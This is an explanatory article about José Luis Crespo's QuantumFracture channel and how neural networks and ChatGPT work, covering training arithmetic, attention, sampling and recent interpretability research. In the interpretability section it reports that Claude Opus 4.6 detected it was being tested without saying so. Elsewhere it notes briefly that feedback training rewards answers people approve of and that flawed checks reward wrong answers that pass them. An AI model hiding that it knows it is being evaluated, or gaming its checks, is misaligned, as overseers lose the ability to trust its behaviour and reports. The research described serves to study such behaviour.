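# José Luis Crespo's QuantumFracture explanations of neural networks and ChatGPT

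## Crespo, his channel and his audience

José Luis Crespo is a Spanish physicist who runs QuantumFracture, a Spanish-language YouTube channel of narrated science animations, usually about quantum mechanics, relativity and cosmology. CreatorDB's *QuantumFracture*, a profile from a marketing-data company, listed the channel at 4.0 million subscribers on June 25, 2026, which places Crespo among the most followed Spanish-language science communicators.

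Artificial intelligence is an awkward subject for a channel like this. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple connected units, called artificial neurons. A large language model, the kind of system behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a large neural network trained to predict what comes next in text, and usually then trained further. Nobody can watch either one work as they can watch a pendulum. So an explainer, meaning a video or talk that teaches a technical subject to non-specialists, has to supply an image, and viewers will reason from that image even if it is a poor one.

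### From physics student to animator

Crespo came to physics through YouTube. In March 2018 he told Jot Down Kids, a Spanish magazine for young readers, that at 14 he had watched *El universo elegante*, a documentary about string theory, on the site. At 16 or 17 he found English-language science channels that covered things he had never seen in books or documentaries, and he wondered why nobody was doing it in Spanish. He started QuantumFracture at university, according to *José Luis Crespo* (2020), an interview by Foro Nuclear, the Spanish nuclear industry's association.

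Crespo gave somewhat different reasons for starting his degree in the two interviews. In 2018 he said he had enrolled because he was curious about physics, and had discovered during the degree that he would rather explain it than work in a laboratory. In 2020 he said he had enrolled because he wanted to spread knowledge. He did not go into research, and said he would have been very bad at it.

Crespo taught himself to animate in Flash, then moved on to the professional tools Premiere and After Effects. In November 2018 a science faculty at Argentina's Universidad Nacional de La Plata recommended the channel to its readers. Its notice, *Quantum Fracture*, described the channel as mainly short videos with narrated animation and mentioned that Crespo was then studying for a master's degree in science communication. Two years later he told Foro Nuclear that the channel had recently gone from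 five-minute animations to a 35-minute documentary. The longer format helps with difficult subjects. Five minutes leaves room for little more than one image, but a half-hour film has time to offer a simplification, let viewers get used to it and then withdraw it.

Crespo has been fairly open about leaving out technical details, which he told Jot Down Kids "en el fondo no importan" (in the end do not matter). He said that physicists care about how to turn an idea into mathematics, but most people do not and want a well-told story. He would have schools teach Newton's laws as a story before any equations, and he credited moving pictures with making it possible to explain abstract ideas such as the nature of space. He still cares about accuracy, and in the same interview he praised the cartoon *Rick and Morty* as comedy but called its treatment of science terrible.

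Still, how much an explanation loses by skipping the mathematics depends on the subject. The explosion of a star is a sequence of events that a narrator can recount. Training a neural network, which means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs score better, is entirely calculation. A story about training has to stand in for the arithmetic, because there are no other events to narrate. Crespo's 2018 remarks were about physics, and it is unclear whether he would apply the same approach unchanged to neural networks.

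Crespo has also been on the outreach staff of the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Madrid and has worked with *Órbita Laika*, a science programme on Spanish public television, according to *José Luis Crespo (QuantumFracture)*, a speaker profile from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (CCCB). A later biography from Tabakalera, a cultural centre in San Sebastián, mentions a podcast called *Hipermovidas* on the audio platform Podimo.

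Some of the channel's videos are joint productions with research institutes. IFIMAC, a condensed-matter physics centre in Madrid, collaborated on one about entropy and thanked the researchers Rafael D. Buscalioni and Marc Meléndez for their contribution in its announcement, *El Cristal que se Alimenta de Entropía*. IGFAE, the Galician high-energy physics institute, released another in September 2021 on quark–gluon plasma, which it presented as the most perfect liquid in the universe. *‘Quark–gluon plasma’, new video in collaboration with Quantum Fracture* (IGFAE, 2021) describes the video as the second of three.

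### AI in the public record

No source found up to December 2026 documents a video or talk by Crespo about AI, his opinions on AI risk, regulation or jobs, or how viewers, teachers or specialists received an AI video of his. The search did not cover the channel's complete list of uploads, so a video about AI may well exist.

His documented talks are about physics. He spoke at the Museo de la Evolución Humana in Burgos on five things people should know about the cosmos, in a series that the museum and the Universidad de Burgos promote together. In early 2025 he gave an hour-long talk at Tabakalera to accompany an exhibition on quantum physics. Tabakalera's announcement, *Todo es Cuántica. Quantum Fracture* (2025), described the talk as a tour of the rules that govern atoms and the technologies that use them.

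Two other explanations of AI could easily be mistaken for Crespo's. The Institute for Theoretical Physics (IFT), where he did outreach, posted a lecture online about the difference between AI and machine learning, the sense in which models are black boxes, how ChatGPT works, and whether society is heading for a dystopia run by machines. IFT's *¿El fin del mundo?* (2024) identifies the speaker on November 16, 2023 as Bryan Zaldívar, a researcher at the IFIC institute in Valencia. Eight days later, a Spanish news site published Uppers' *Cómo funciona ChatGPT realmente por dentro explicado muy sencillo* (2023), in which Dani Sánchez-Crespo, a science communicator with a similar surname, explains three phases of ChatGPT's training.

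Crespo's one documented position on technology policy concerns nuclear power. In December 2020 he told Foro Nuclear that some of the pathways to zero emissions described by the UN's climate panel include nuclear power and some do not. He then said that he personally favoured using more of it, and that going without seemed "a bit suicidal." He thus kept the panel's findings separate from his own preference. His position on nuclear power does not show what he thinks about AI.

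### An audience that predates ChatGPT

In 2018 QuantumFracture was already large for a science channel, and most of its growth came soon afterwards. The best comparison with its Spanish-language peers is Universitat Jaume I's list of science and culture communicators, *Comunicadores de ciencia en diferentes plataformas* (2024), which gives QuantumFracture 3.01 million YouTube subscribers. Only the music communicator Jaime Altozano's channel has more on the list, with 3.11 million. The general science channel CdeCiencia has 1.46 million and the physics channel Date un Voltio 1.09 million. DotCSV, where Carlos Santana explains AI full time, has 636,000.

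| Date | YouTube subscribers | Total views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | over 500,000 | not given | Jot Down Kids |
| May 2019 | over 1.5 million | over 84 million | CCCB |
| December 2020 | almost 2.5 million | over 160 million | Foro Nuclear |
| 2024 list, date of count not given | 3.01 million | not given | Universitat Jaume I |
| Early 2025 | over 3.7 million | not given | Tabakalera |
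| June 2026 | 4.0 million | not given | CreatorDB |

These figures are rounded and come from different sources, so the growth rates are approximate. The channel gained about a million subscribers in the 14 months to May 2019 and nearly another million in the next 19 months. The next 1.2 million took about four years. The university's count is probably older than the list it appears in. If it were current, the channel would have gained about 700,000 subscribers in under a year, during a period when its growth had otherwise slowed.

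By December 2020, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, QuantumFracture had already reached about three fifths of its 2026 size, so most of this audience came for physics. The subscriber count suggests Crespo's reach but doesn't measure what viewers think of anything he may have said about AI. While Santana's subscribers chose a channel about AI, an AI explainer on QuantumFracture would go out to nearly five times as many subscribers, largely people who never went looking for the subject and may have no second source to check it against.

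### Watching, liking and learning

Subscriber counts may include people who subscribed years ago and never came back. Views are a better measure of Crespo's audience, but they count playbacks rather than people and don't show how much of a video anyone watched. Going by totals from CCCB and Foro Nuclear, the channel gathered about 76 million views between May 2019 and December 2020, or some four million a month. In 2018, when he had between 500,000 and 600,000 subscribers, Crespo told Jot Down Kids that a new video might reach 200,000 people in its first week. Even if all those viewers were subscribers, most subscribers had not watched it by then. Adding up followers across platforms is less reliable still, because CreatorDB's total of 5.6 million across YouTube, Instagram and TikTok counts a person who follows Crespo on all three sites three times.

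The evidence that people like the videos is weaker and comes mostly from Crespo himself. He told Foro Nuclear that the universe and quantum physics always do well, and that audiences love anything "mind-blowing and almost magic." He had not expected the interest in his videos on how Starlink, the satellite internet network, affects astronomers. ChatGPT seems magical, which should draw viewers, but a good explanation of a language model has to make it seem less so.

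Comments are mixed evidence. Commenters are self-selected, and praise for a video's clarity shows only that the viewer felt they understood, which is possible even if they have the wrong idea. Critical comments can be more useful, because a single knowledgeable viewer can catch an error. Crespo said that negative comments weigh ten times as much on him as positive ones, and that he pays some attention to constructive criticism because it helps him improve, but this doesn't establish how often he has corrected a video.

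Endorsement by specialists is better evidence of accuracy than popularity, but weaker than a check of the content. The La Plata faculty evidently thought the channel suitable for its readers, though its notice does not mention any use in class. The joint videos with the Madrid and Galician institutes are stronger evidence of quality, since the physicists involved had a chance to catch mistakes before release. But those physicists were also partners with an interest in promoting their field, so their involvement was not independent review, and an expert on entropy would not necessarily catch errors about neural networks.

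Finding out whether viewers learned something requires testing them, because views and kind comments don't measure understanding. A reasonable design would question viewers before and after a video, compare them with people who spent the same time reading a text, and include problems that the video never mentioned. For example, viewers who had heard the narrator say that a language model predicts the next word could be asked why it might invent a plausible book title. Working out the answer from that phrase would show that they understood how the model works and had not just memorized the phrase.

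### Judging an analogy

One way to judge an explanation without testing its audience is to examine the analogies it uses. An analogy lets a viewer borrow conclusions from something familiar, but only some of them hold for the new subject, and a newcomer usually cannot tell which. To sort them, it helps to ask what each part of the analogy stands for, which true conclusion it helps the viewer reach, and which false one it suggests.

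An interviewer from Foro Nuclear mentioned Crespo's recent video "Atomic nuclei are not like that" and asked him what nuclei are like. Crespo wanted to replace the school textbook picture, in which little balls stuck together represent protons and neutrons bound by a force. A viewer can correctly conclude from this picture that a nucleus has a definite number of parts, but is also likely to conclude, wrongly, that each part sits still in a definite place. Crespo explained that the position and speed of every proton and neutron are undefined.

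He instead offered a small cloud for each particle, representing the probability of finding it. The cloud conveys the uncertainty correctly, but it could suggest that a particle is spread out and divisible like a real cloud. No measurement finds half a proton in one place and half in another. The cloud is a good replacement for viewers who already know the picture of particles as balls, but it may not be for a child who has not yet learned that nuclei have parts, so any judgment of the analogy should consider the audience.

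In an animated video, the picture can contradict the narration. A narrator may say that particles have no fixed position while the animation shows them as balls in definite places. The three questions therefore apply to what viewers see as much as to what they hear.

The same test can be applied to a comparison from the AI channel DotCSV, reported in Jot Down Kids' *Dot CSV nos movemos hacia un futuro donde las maquinas seran capaces* (2022), that brains inspired artificial neural networks as birds inspired aeroplanes. The bird stands for the brain, the plane for the network, and flight for whatever both of them do. The true conclusion is that engineers can take an idea from nature without copying the mechanism, so the word "neuron" doesn't prove that a network works like a brain. The false conclusion comes from the third part. Birds and planes both fly, but people disagree about whether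 brains and networks both think, or learn in the same sense, and the comparison implies that they do.

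## How neural networks learn

One round of training fits in a few lines of arithmetic, and most popular analogies are easier to judge after seeing it.

### From one neuron to many

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers and produces one. It multiplies each input by a weight, which sets how much that input counts and in which direction, then adds up the results and one more number, called the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. In *Redes neuronales*, a beginner's guide in Spanish, Alvarez Romero (2024) calls adjusting the weights the key to how a network works.

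So far this is the formula for fitting a straight line to data. DotCSV's *¿Qué es una Red Neuronal?* introduces the neuron to Spanish-speaking viewers by relating it to linear regression. Most neurons then apply a nonlinear function to the result. A common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

A network can do very little without a nonlinear function, even though the function looks trivial. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. A neuron without a nonlinear function can't do this. If either switch alone raises the output from 0 to 1, both together raise it to 2. Adding more such neurons doesn't help, because a sum of straight-line formulas is another straight-line formula.

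Two neurons with ReLU solve the problem. Both add up the switches, but one has a bias of −1. With zero, one or two switches on, the neuron without a bias gives 0, 1 and 2, and the neuron with the bias gives 0, 0 and 1. A final neuron subtracts twice the second set of numbers from the first and gets 0, 1 and 0.

Larger networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. CATEDU (2026), an educational technology centre in Aragon, gives the usual example of a system that analyses images. Its early layers may detect edges or colours, later ones shapes or textures, and the last ones whole objects such as cars or animals. Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons, but what each layer detects normally emerges during training.

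### One step of training

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a neural network's output is. During training, gradient descent changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

For example, a single neuron with no nonlinear function might have inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.1. Its output is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.1. If the target is 1, the error (output minus target) is −0.9, and the loss, defined here as half the squared error, is 0.405.

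The gradient for each parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. With this loss, the gradient for a weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input. The bias behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1. Each parameter is then updated by subtracting its gradient times a step size, here 0.1.

| Parameter | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on input 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.59 |
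| Weight on input 2 | −0.25 | −1.8 | −0.07 |
| Bias | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.19 |

The new output is 0.59 − 0.14 + 0.19, or 0.64, and the loss has fallen to about 0.065. The second weight changed twice as much as the first because its input was twice as large. Another step on the same example would raise the output to 0.856.

In practice, training usually averages the gradients over a batch of examples, adjusts the parameters, and then moves on to another batch. A change that helps with one example may hurt on another, so the parameters end up as a compromise among all of them. Language models are trained in the same way, with pieces of text as the examples.

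In a network with several layers, an early weight affects the loss only through the neurons that come after it. Backpropagation computes the gradients in this case by starting from the error at the end and working backwards. Suppose the neuron above, before any training, passes its output of 0.1 to a second neuron with a weight of 0.5 and no bias. The final output is 0.05 and the error is −0.95. Multiplying that error by the second neuron's weight gives −0.475, which replaces the earlier −0.9 in the calculation. The gradients for the two original weights are therefore −0.475 and −0.95.

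Backpropagation computes every gradient from one run forwards through the network and one backwards, because each layer reuses the numbers already computed for the layer after it. Nudging each parameter separately and running the network again to see the effect would take a billion runs for a billion parameters. Backpropagation only computes the gradients. Gradient descent then uses them to change the parameters, though explainers often don't distinguish between the two.

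They also tend to credit backpropagation to a single inventor. *Artificial Intelligence with Neural Networks Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry 2024* (Mahecha-Gómez, 2025) credits Geoffrey Hinton with developing it in 1986. But Hinton wrote the well-known 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970.

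### The brain, the levers and the hill

Popular explanations of how neural networks learn often reuse a few images, none of them documented in Crespo's own work. The oldest is the comparison with the brain. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), which announced the award to Hinton and John Hopfield, likens the connections in a network to synapses that can become stronger or weaker. This comparison correctly suggests that what a network has learned is stored in the strengths of its connections rather than in a list of written rules.

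The announcement's example of training is to develop stronger connections between nodes that have high values at the same time. That rule fits the network Hopfield invented, which stores patterns and recreates them, but it isn't gradient descent, which adjusts weights according to how wrong the output was. The announcement's rule ignores that error. If the target in the worked example had been 0 instead of 1, gradient descent would have lowered the weights instead of raising them, even with the same inputs and output. A reader who took the announcement's example as a general account would misunderstand how ChatGPT was trained.

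The word "learning" also causes problems. CATEDU's *Tipos de aprendizaje* (2026), a text about AI in education, warns that machines have no curiosity, no intention to improve and no awareness of what they do. It defines learning in AI as using data to adjust a mathematical model so that it makes fewer errors at a particular task. This describes the worked step well. The text also says that the machine only detects numerical regularities and doesn't understand content, but that doesn't follow from the definition. A process without understanding can produce something that understands, as natural selection produced people.

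Comparing parameters to levers, or to the dials on a machine, avoids most of this. It shows that training changes numbers rather than writing rules or adding parts. It also helps viewers picture the scale. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the number of parameters updated at each step in the millions or billions.

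On a crane, however, each lever does one thing, and an operator who knows the machine can choose the right one. The effect of a weight depends on its input. In the worked example, raising the second weight by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, but it would do nothing if the second input were 0. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. This is evidence against a conclusion viewers may draw from the comparison, that when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, an engineer can find the lever for that fact. An animation that showed a hand on the levers would also be wrong, since no person chooses the settings.

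The image of walking downhill describes gradient descent. A position on the hillside stands for the current values of all the parameters, the height for the loss and the slope for the gradient. A walker in fog can get lower by feeling the slope underfoot, and training can likewise improve a network without anyone knowing the best settings. The image also explains why steps have to be small. With a step size of 0.5, the worked example's output would have jumped from 0.1 to 2.8, twice as far from the target as it started.

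Dead ends seem to be much rarer in training than viewers may expect from the hillside analogy. A walker gets stuck in a hollow when the ground rises on all sides. A hillside has two horizontal dimensions, but a large network has billions, and the ground must rise along every one of them to form a true hollow. The hill also changes shape a little with each new batch of examples. The lowest point isn't quite the goal, because a network can reach a very low loss by memorizing its training examples and still do badly on new ones. Developers check for this with examples they kept out of training.

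A ball rolling into a valley would be the natural way for a physics channel to animate gradient descent. A careful narrator would need to mention that a ball gathers speed as it rolls, while each step of plain gradient descent depends only on the slope at that point. The comparison fits some widely used versions better because they add a form of momentum.

### Is a neural network a black box?

Many explainers add that a network is a black box. Anyone who has a model's parameters can see inside it and repeat every multiplication, but ChatGPT's users can't, because OpenAI keeps its parameters private. Researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean that the mathematics of a trained network is known exactly, but not why those operations produce the behaviour people see, as Anthropic described the problem in 2023. By late 2026 this description was too pessimistic about individual neurons,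 but still largely right about a model's behaviour as a whole.

Early attempts to understand neural networks by checking what activates individual neurons were discouraging. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

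Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and treats each neuron as two "neuron poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

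In this account, much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that branch out as they learn. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron had unrelated jobs. The example is persuasive, but it also shows that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, describes the audits as preliminary and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

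Other work supports the general direction with firmer measurements. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, meaning that only a few units matter at a time. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They reported this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay.

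Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do, then tested whether another model could use them. Given a description, the model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely about anything close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

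Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to that fact.

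The old picture of neurons as arbitrary jumbles looks wrong, at least for the open models tested so far. It is less clear how far this helps with larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from a single model. That model uses only selected blocks of its neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks, layer by layer.

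The reply extended the measurement to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many per token, and someone tracing how it reached an answer would have to follow all of them.

It is also unclear whether the descriptions still work on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, calls for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to get around its safeguards. These requests are sensible because people most need explanations for unusual cases.

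*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text reveals less. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). These changes suggest that some of the people best placed to achieve full understanding don't expect it soon. They don't prove that it is impossible, and Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's results only ten days before Lindsey's update.

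Partial understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to turn another's internal activations into ordinary sentences. A third model then has to reconstruct the activations from the sentences alone, and the accuracy of the reconstruction provides a score for improving the method.

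Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had detected that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training rewards sentences that allow a good reconstruction and does not directly reward true ones.

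## How ChatGPT produces text

The arithmetic of training is not specific to language. A neural network takes in and puts out numbers, so a chatbot needs a way to convert text into numbers and back. It also needs a network design that lets words affect one another's meaning.

There is no explanation of these steps by Crespo to examine, but *¿Qué son los LLM?* offers a useful comparison. Raquel Fernández, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Amsterdam, wrote the five-page guide for the EduCaixa schools programme. It describes language models as they stood in 2023, and most of its explanation still holds, though one of its conclusions does not.

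### Tokens and vectors

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A small program cuts the text into these pieces and replaces each one with its number on the list. Common words usually get one token, while longer or rarer words get several, so "exactamente" might become "exact" and "amente". The first ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3, whose list had about 50,000 tokens.

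Fernández writes about words instead, and says the list of possible next words is as long as the dictionary. This simplification is reasonable for a school guide, but it leaves out two effects of working with pieces of words. The model can write words that are in no dictionary, and it receives "exactamente" as two numbers rather than eleven letters, which is much of the reason chatbots used to miscount the letters in a word.

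The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In *Grandes modelos de lenguaje (LLM)*, the Spanish translation of a popular English explainer, Lee and Trott compare these vectors to the coordinates of cities. Washington's coordinates, [38.9, 77], are close to New York's, [40.7, 74], because the cities are close to each other. Similarly, the vector for "cat" is close to those for "dog" and "kitten". Two numbers are enough for a map, but the largest version of GPT-3 used 12,288 for each token.

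The comparison explains distance well but doesn't show that directions can also carry meaning. Google researchers working with an earlier system subtracted the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest", added "small", and got a result closest to "smallest". On a map, travelling from London by the distance and direction that separate Washington from New York doesn't lead anywhere significant. Geographers also chose latitude and longitude deliberately, whereas training sets the numbers in a vector, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. Because the numbers come from the way people use words, they reflect people's prejudices. Lee and Trott mention models in which "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "nurse".

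### How attention works

One fixed vector per word isn't enough, because "banco" may be a place that lends money or the bank of a river. Attention lets a model draw information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. From each token's vector, the network computes a query, which represents what information would be relevant to that token, and a key, which represents what information the token contains. It multiplies the current token's query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results, with a higher total meaning a better match.

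Take "su" (his) in Lee and Trott's example, "John busca en su banco cambio de un". Suppose its query is [2, 0], the key for "John" is [1, 0] and the key for "busca" is [0, 1]. The totals are 2 and 0. If these were the only two candidates, the network would convert the totals into weights of about 88% and 12%, and the vector for "su" would take in information from the two words in those proportions. (Real models also rescale the totals first.)

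Lee and Trott compare this to a dating app for words, in which each word has one list of what it is looking for and another describing itself. They add that the network does the matching, not the words. The two lists convey queries and keys well, but attention blends information from many tokens in unequal amounts rather than pairing them off as a dating app does.

The matching is also one-way. Each token in a GPT model has access only to itself and the tokens before it, so "su" can draw on "John" but not the reverse. In Lee and Trott's diagram, the network identifies "banco" as a financial institution, but the best clue, "cambio" (change), comes later. A GPT model could use that clue only when processing "cambio" and the tokens after it. Lee and Trott do warn readers not to take the details of the diagram too seriously.

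The largest GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads that ran this operation separately, so the model ran it 9,216 times for every new token. After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through ordinary artificial neurons.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced some of this in the older GPT-2 by studying how it completes a sentence about two shoppers, Mary and John, in which John hands somebody a drink. Lee and Trott describe nine attention heads that contribute to the answer "Mary". Two mark the second "John" as a repeat, four use that mark to stop the name from being copied, and three copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. This small procedure for working out who receives the drink is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model just looks up which words usually go together.

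### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the model gives every token on its list a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Fernández gives the example "Hoy hace…" (Today it is…), for which she considers "sol" and "mucho" possible continuations but "casa" (house) almost impossible. Suppose a model had only these three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "sol" is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 66.5%. The table also shows the effect of one training step on a text that continues with "mucho".

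| Next token | Score | Probability | Score after training step | Probability after training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sol | 2 | 66.5% | 1.933 | 63.8% |
| mucho | 1 | 24.5% | 1.076 | 27.1% |
| casa | 0 | 9.0% | −0.009 | 9.1% |

The 9% for "casa" is unrealistically high. A score of −8 would bring it down to about 0.003%.

Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities rather than always picking the most likely one, so "mucho" would come up about one time in four. This is one reason the same question can get different answers. Developers can adjust the randomness by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "sol" rises to 86.7%, and at 2 it falls to 50.6%.

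After "Hoy hace mucho", the likely continuations include "calor" and "frío". The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

These probabilities don't measure truth, so an invented book title can consist entirely of tokens that were likely when the model chose them. Fernández warns pupils that language models have no mechanism to ensure that what they write is true. Today's chatbots can search the web or run a calculation before answering, which helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

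In the training step, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Here that token is "mucho", so the loss is −ln(0.245), or about 1.41. The gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. That gives 0.665 for "sol", −0.755 for "mucho" and 0.090 for "casa". With a step size of 0.1, the score for "mucho" goes up, the other two go down, and the loss falls to 1.31. The probability of "casa" rises slightly even though its score falls, because the score for "sol" falls more. In a real network, training changes the parameters that produce the scores rather than the scores themselves.

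Fernández illustrates the same correction with the sentence "Leí un cómic muy entretenido". Given "Leí un" (I read a), the model in her diagram spreads its probability over many words, and training should move "cómic" towards 100% and everything else towards zero. That target is correct for this sentence, but a pupil might not realise that even a fully trained model would be uncertain. Other training texts continue with "libro" or "artículo", and training on them raises the probabilities of those words instead. If 60 out of every 100 training texts continued "Hoy hace" with "sol", and nothing earlier in the texts helped to predict which ones did, the average loss would be lowest when the model gave "sol" a probability of 60%.

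### From predicting text to getting results

A model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Fernández describes two further training phases that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Workers first wrote example conversations between a person and a chatbot, and the model learned to predict these as it had other text. Other workers then rated the model's answers, and training encouraged the kind they preferred. She also tells pupils that these workers' pay and conditions were not ideal, a point technical explainers often omit.

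She describes workers labelling answers as good or bad, which is slightly too simple. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT that the workers had ranked several alternative answers. Developers use such rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers score 2 and 1, the same formula as before predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. In a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, so it learns to produce what people approve of, which is not always correct.

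In a more recent kind of training, a program checks the results, so nobody has to rate them. OpenAI's o1 model made this approach well known in September 2024, the year after Fernández's guide. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a calculation with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75 (1 minus the average), and those in the other six less likely, with a strength of 0.25.

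This is crude, because every token in a correct attempt gets credit, including any mistakes. Over many problems, though, methods that tend to work become more common. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps, which help because the model can use the steps it has already written to produce the next ones. Working out 17 × 24 is easier once 340 and 68 are written down. The approach works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but a flawed check will also reward wrong answers that pass it.

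### "It only predicts the next word"

People use this sentence to make claims about how a model outputs text, what its developers trained it to do, and what it is capable of. Each claim needs different evidence.

The sentence describes ChatGPT's output closely enough, if "word" means "token". But the network can produce one token at a time and still represent something about later ones. After "Abrió la puerta con" (She opened the door with), the next token might be "un" or "una", depending on the gender of a noun the model hasn't written yet. To favour "una" for the right reason, the network has to represent somehow that "llave" (key), a feminine noun, is probably coming.

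This description of training fits the original GPT-3 but leaves out much of what developers do now. When a model is rewarded for solving a problem, there is no existing next word to predict, so its probabilities become more like a policy for what to write. The word "only" also understates what a model can learn in the earlier stage. A network can't memorize every multiplication that might appear in a text, so the best way to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" is to learn to multiply. Training doesn't guarantee that it will, and early language models were bad at arithmetic, but the prediction task doesn't rule it out.

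Finding out what a model can do requires testing it. A mathematician also types a proof one character at a time, and nobody judges the proof by how it was typed. Even so, several Spanish-language explainers inferred limits on ability directly from the mechanism. Fernández wrote that people attribute intelligence, logical reasoning and emotions to machines that only appear to have them, and that language models lack these traits. Mensaje's *ChatGPT mas preguntas que certezas* (2023), an article in a Chilean magazine, said more bluntly that ChatGPT does not understand what it reads, let alone reason. A CATEDU text with a 2026 copyright still contrasts the appearance of thinking or reasoning with the reality, which it describes as learning patterns from enormous amounts of text.

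They had good reason to be cautious. People readily assume that anything fluent is intelligent, but fluency is weak evidence of reasoning, and the chatbots of early 2023 wrote beautifully while failing simple logic puzzles. Still, learning from patterns doesn't rule out reasoning, because some of the patterns in text are patterns of valid argument.

Much better evidence came on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most specialists had believed the conjecture, according to a Meetup notice for a talk by the mathematical physicist Ondřej Kubů, so repeating the majority view would have given the wrong answer. According to the same notice, the model used algebraic number theory, a subject from outside the field, and Tim Gowers and eight other leading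 mathematicians verified the result.

The mathematicians checked the argument itself, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how intelligent it sounds. The model surely recombined ideas from its training data to some extent, as mathematicians do with what they have read, but the problem had been open for 80 years, so there was no disproof to copy.

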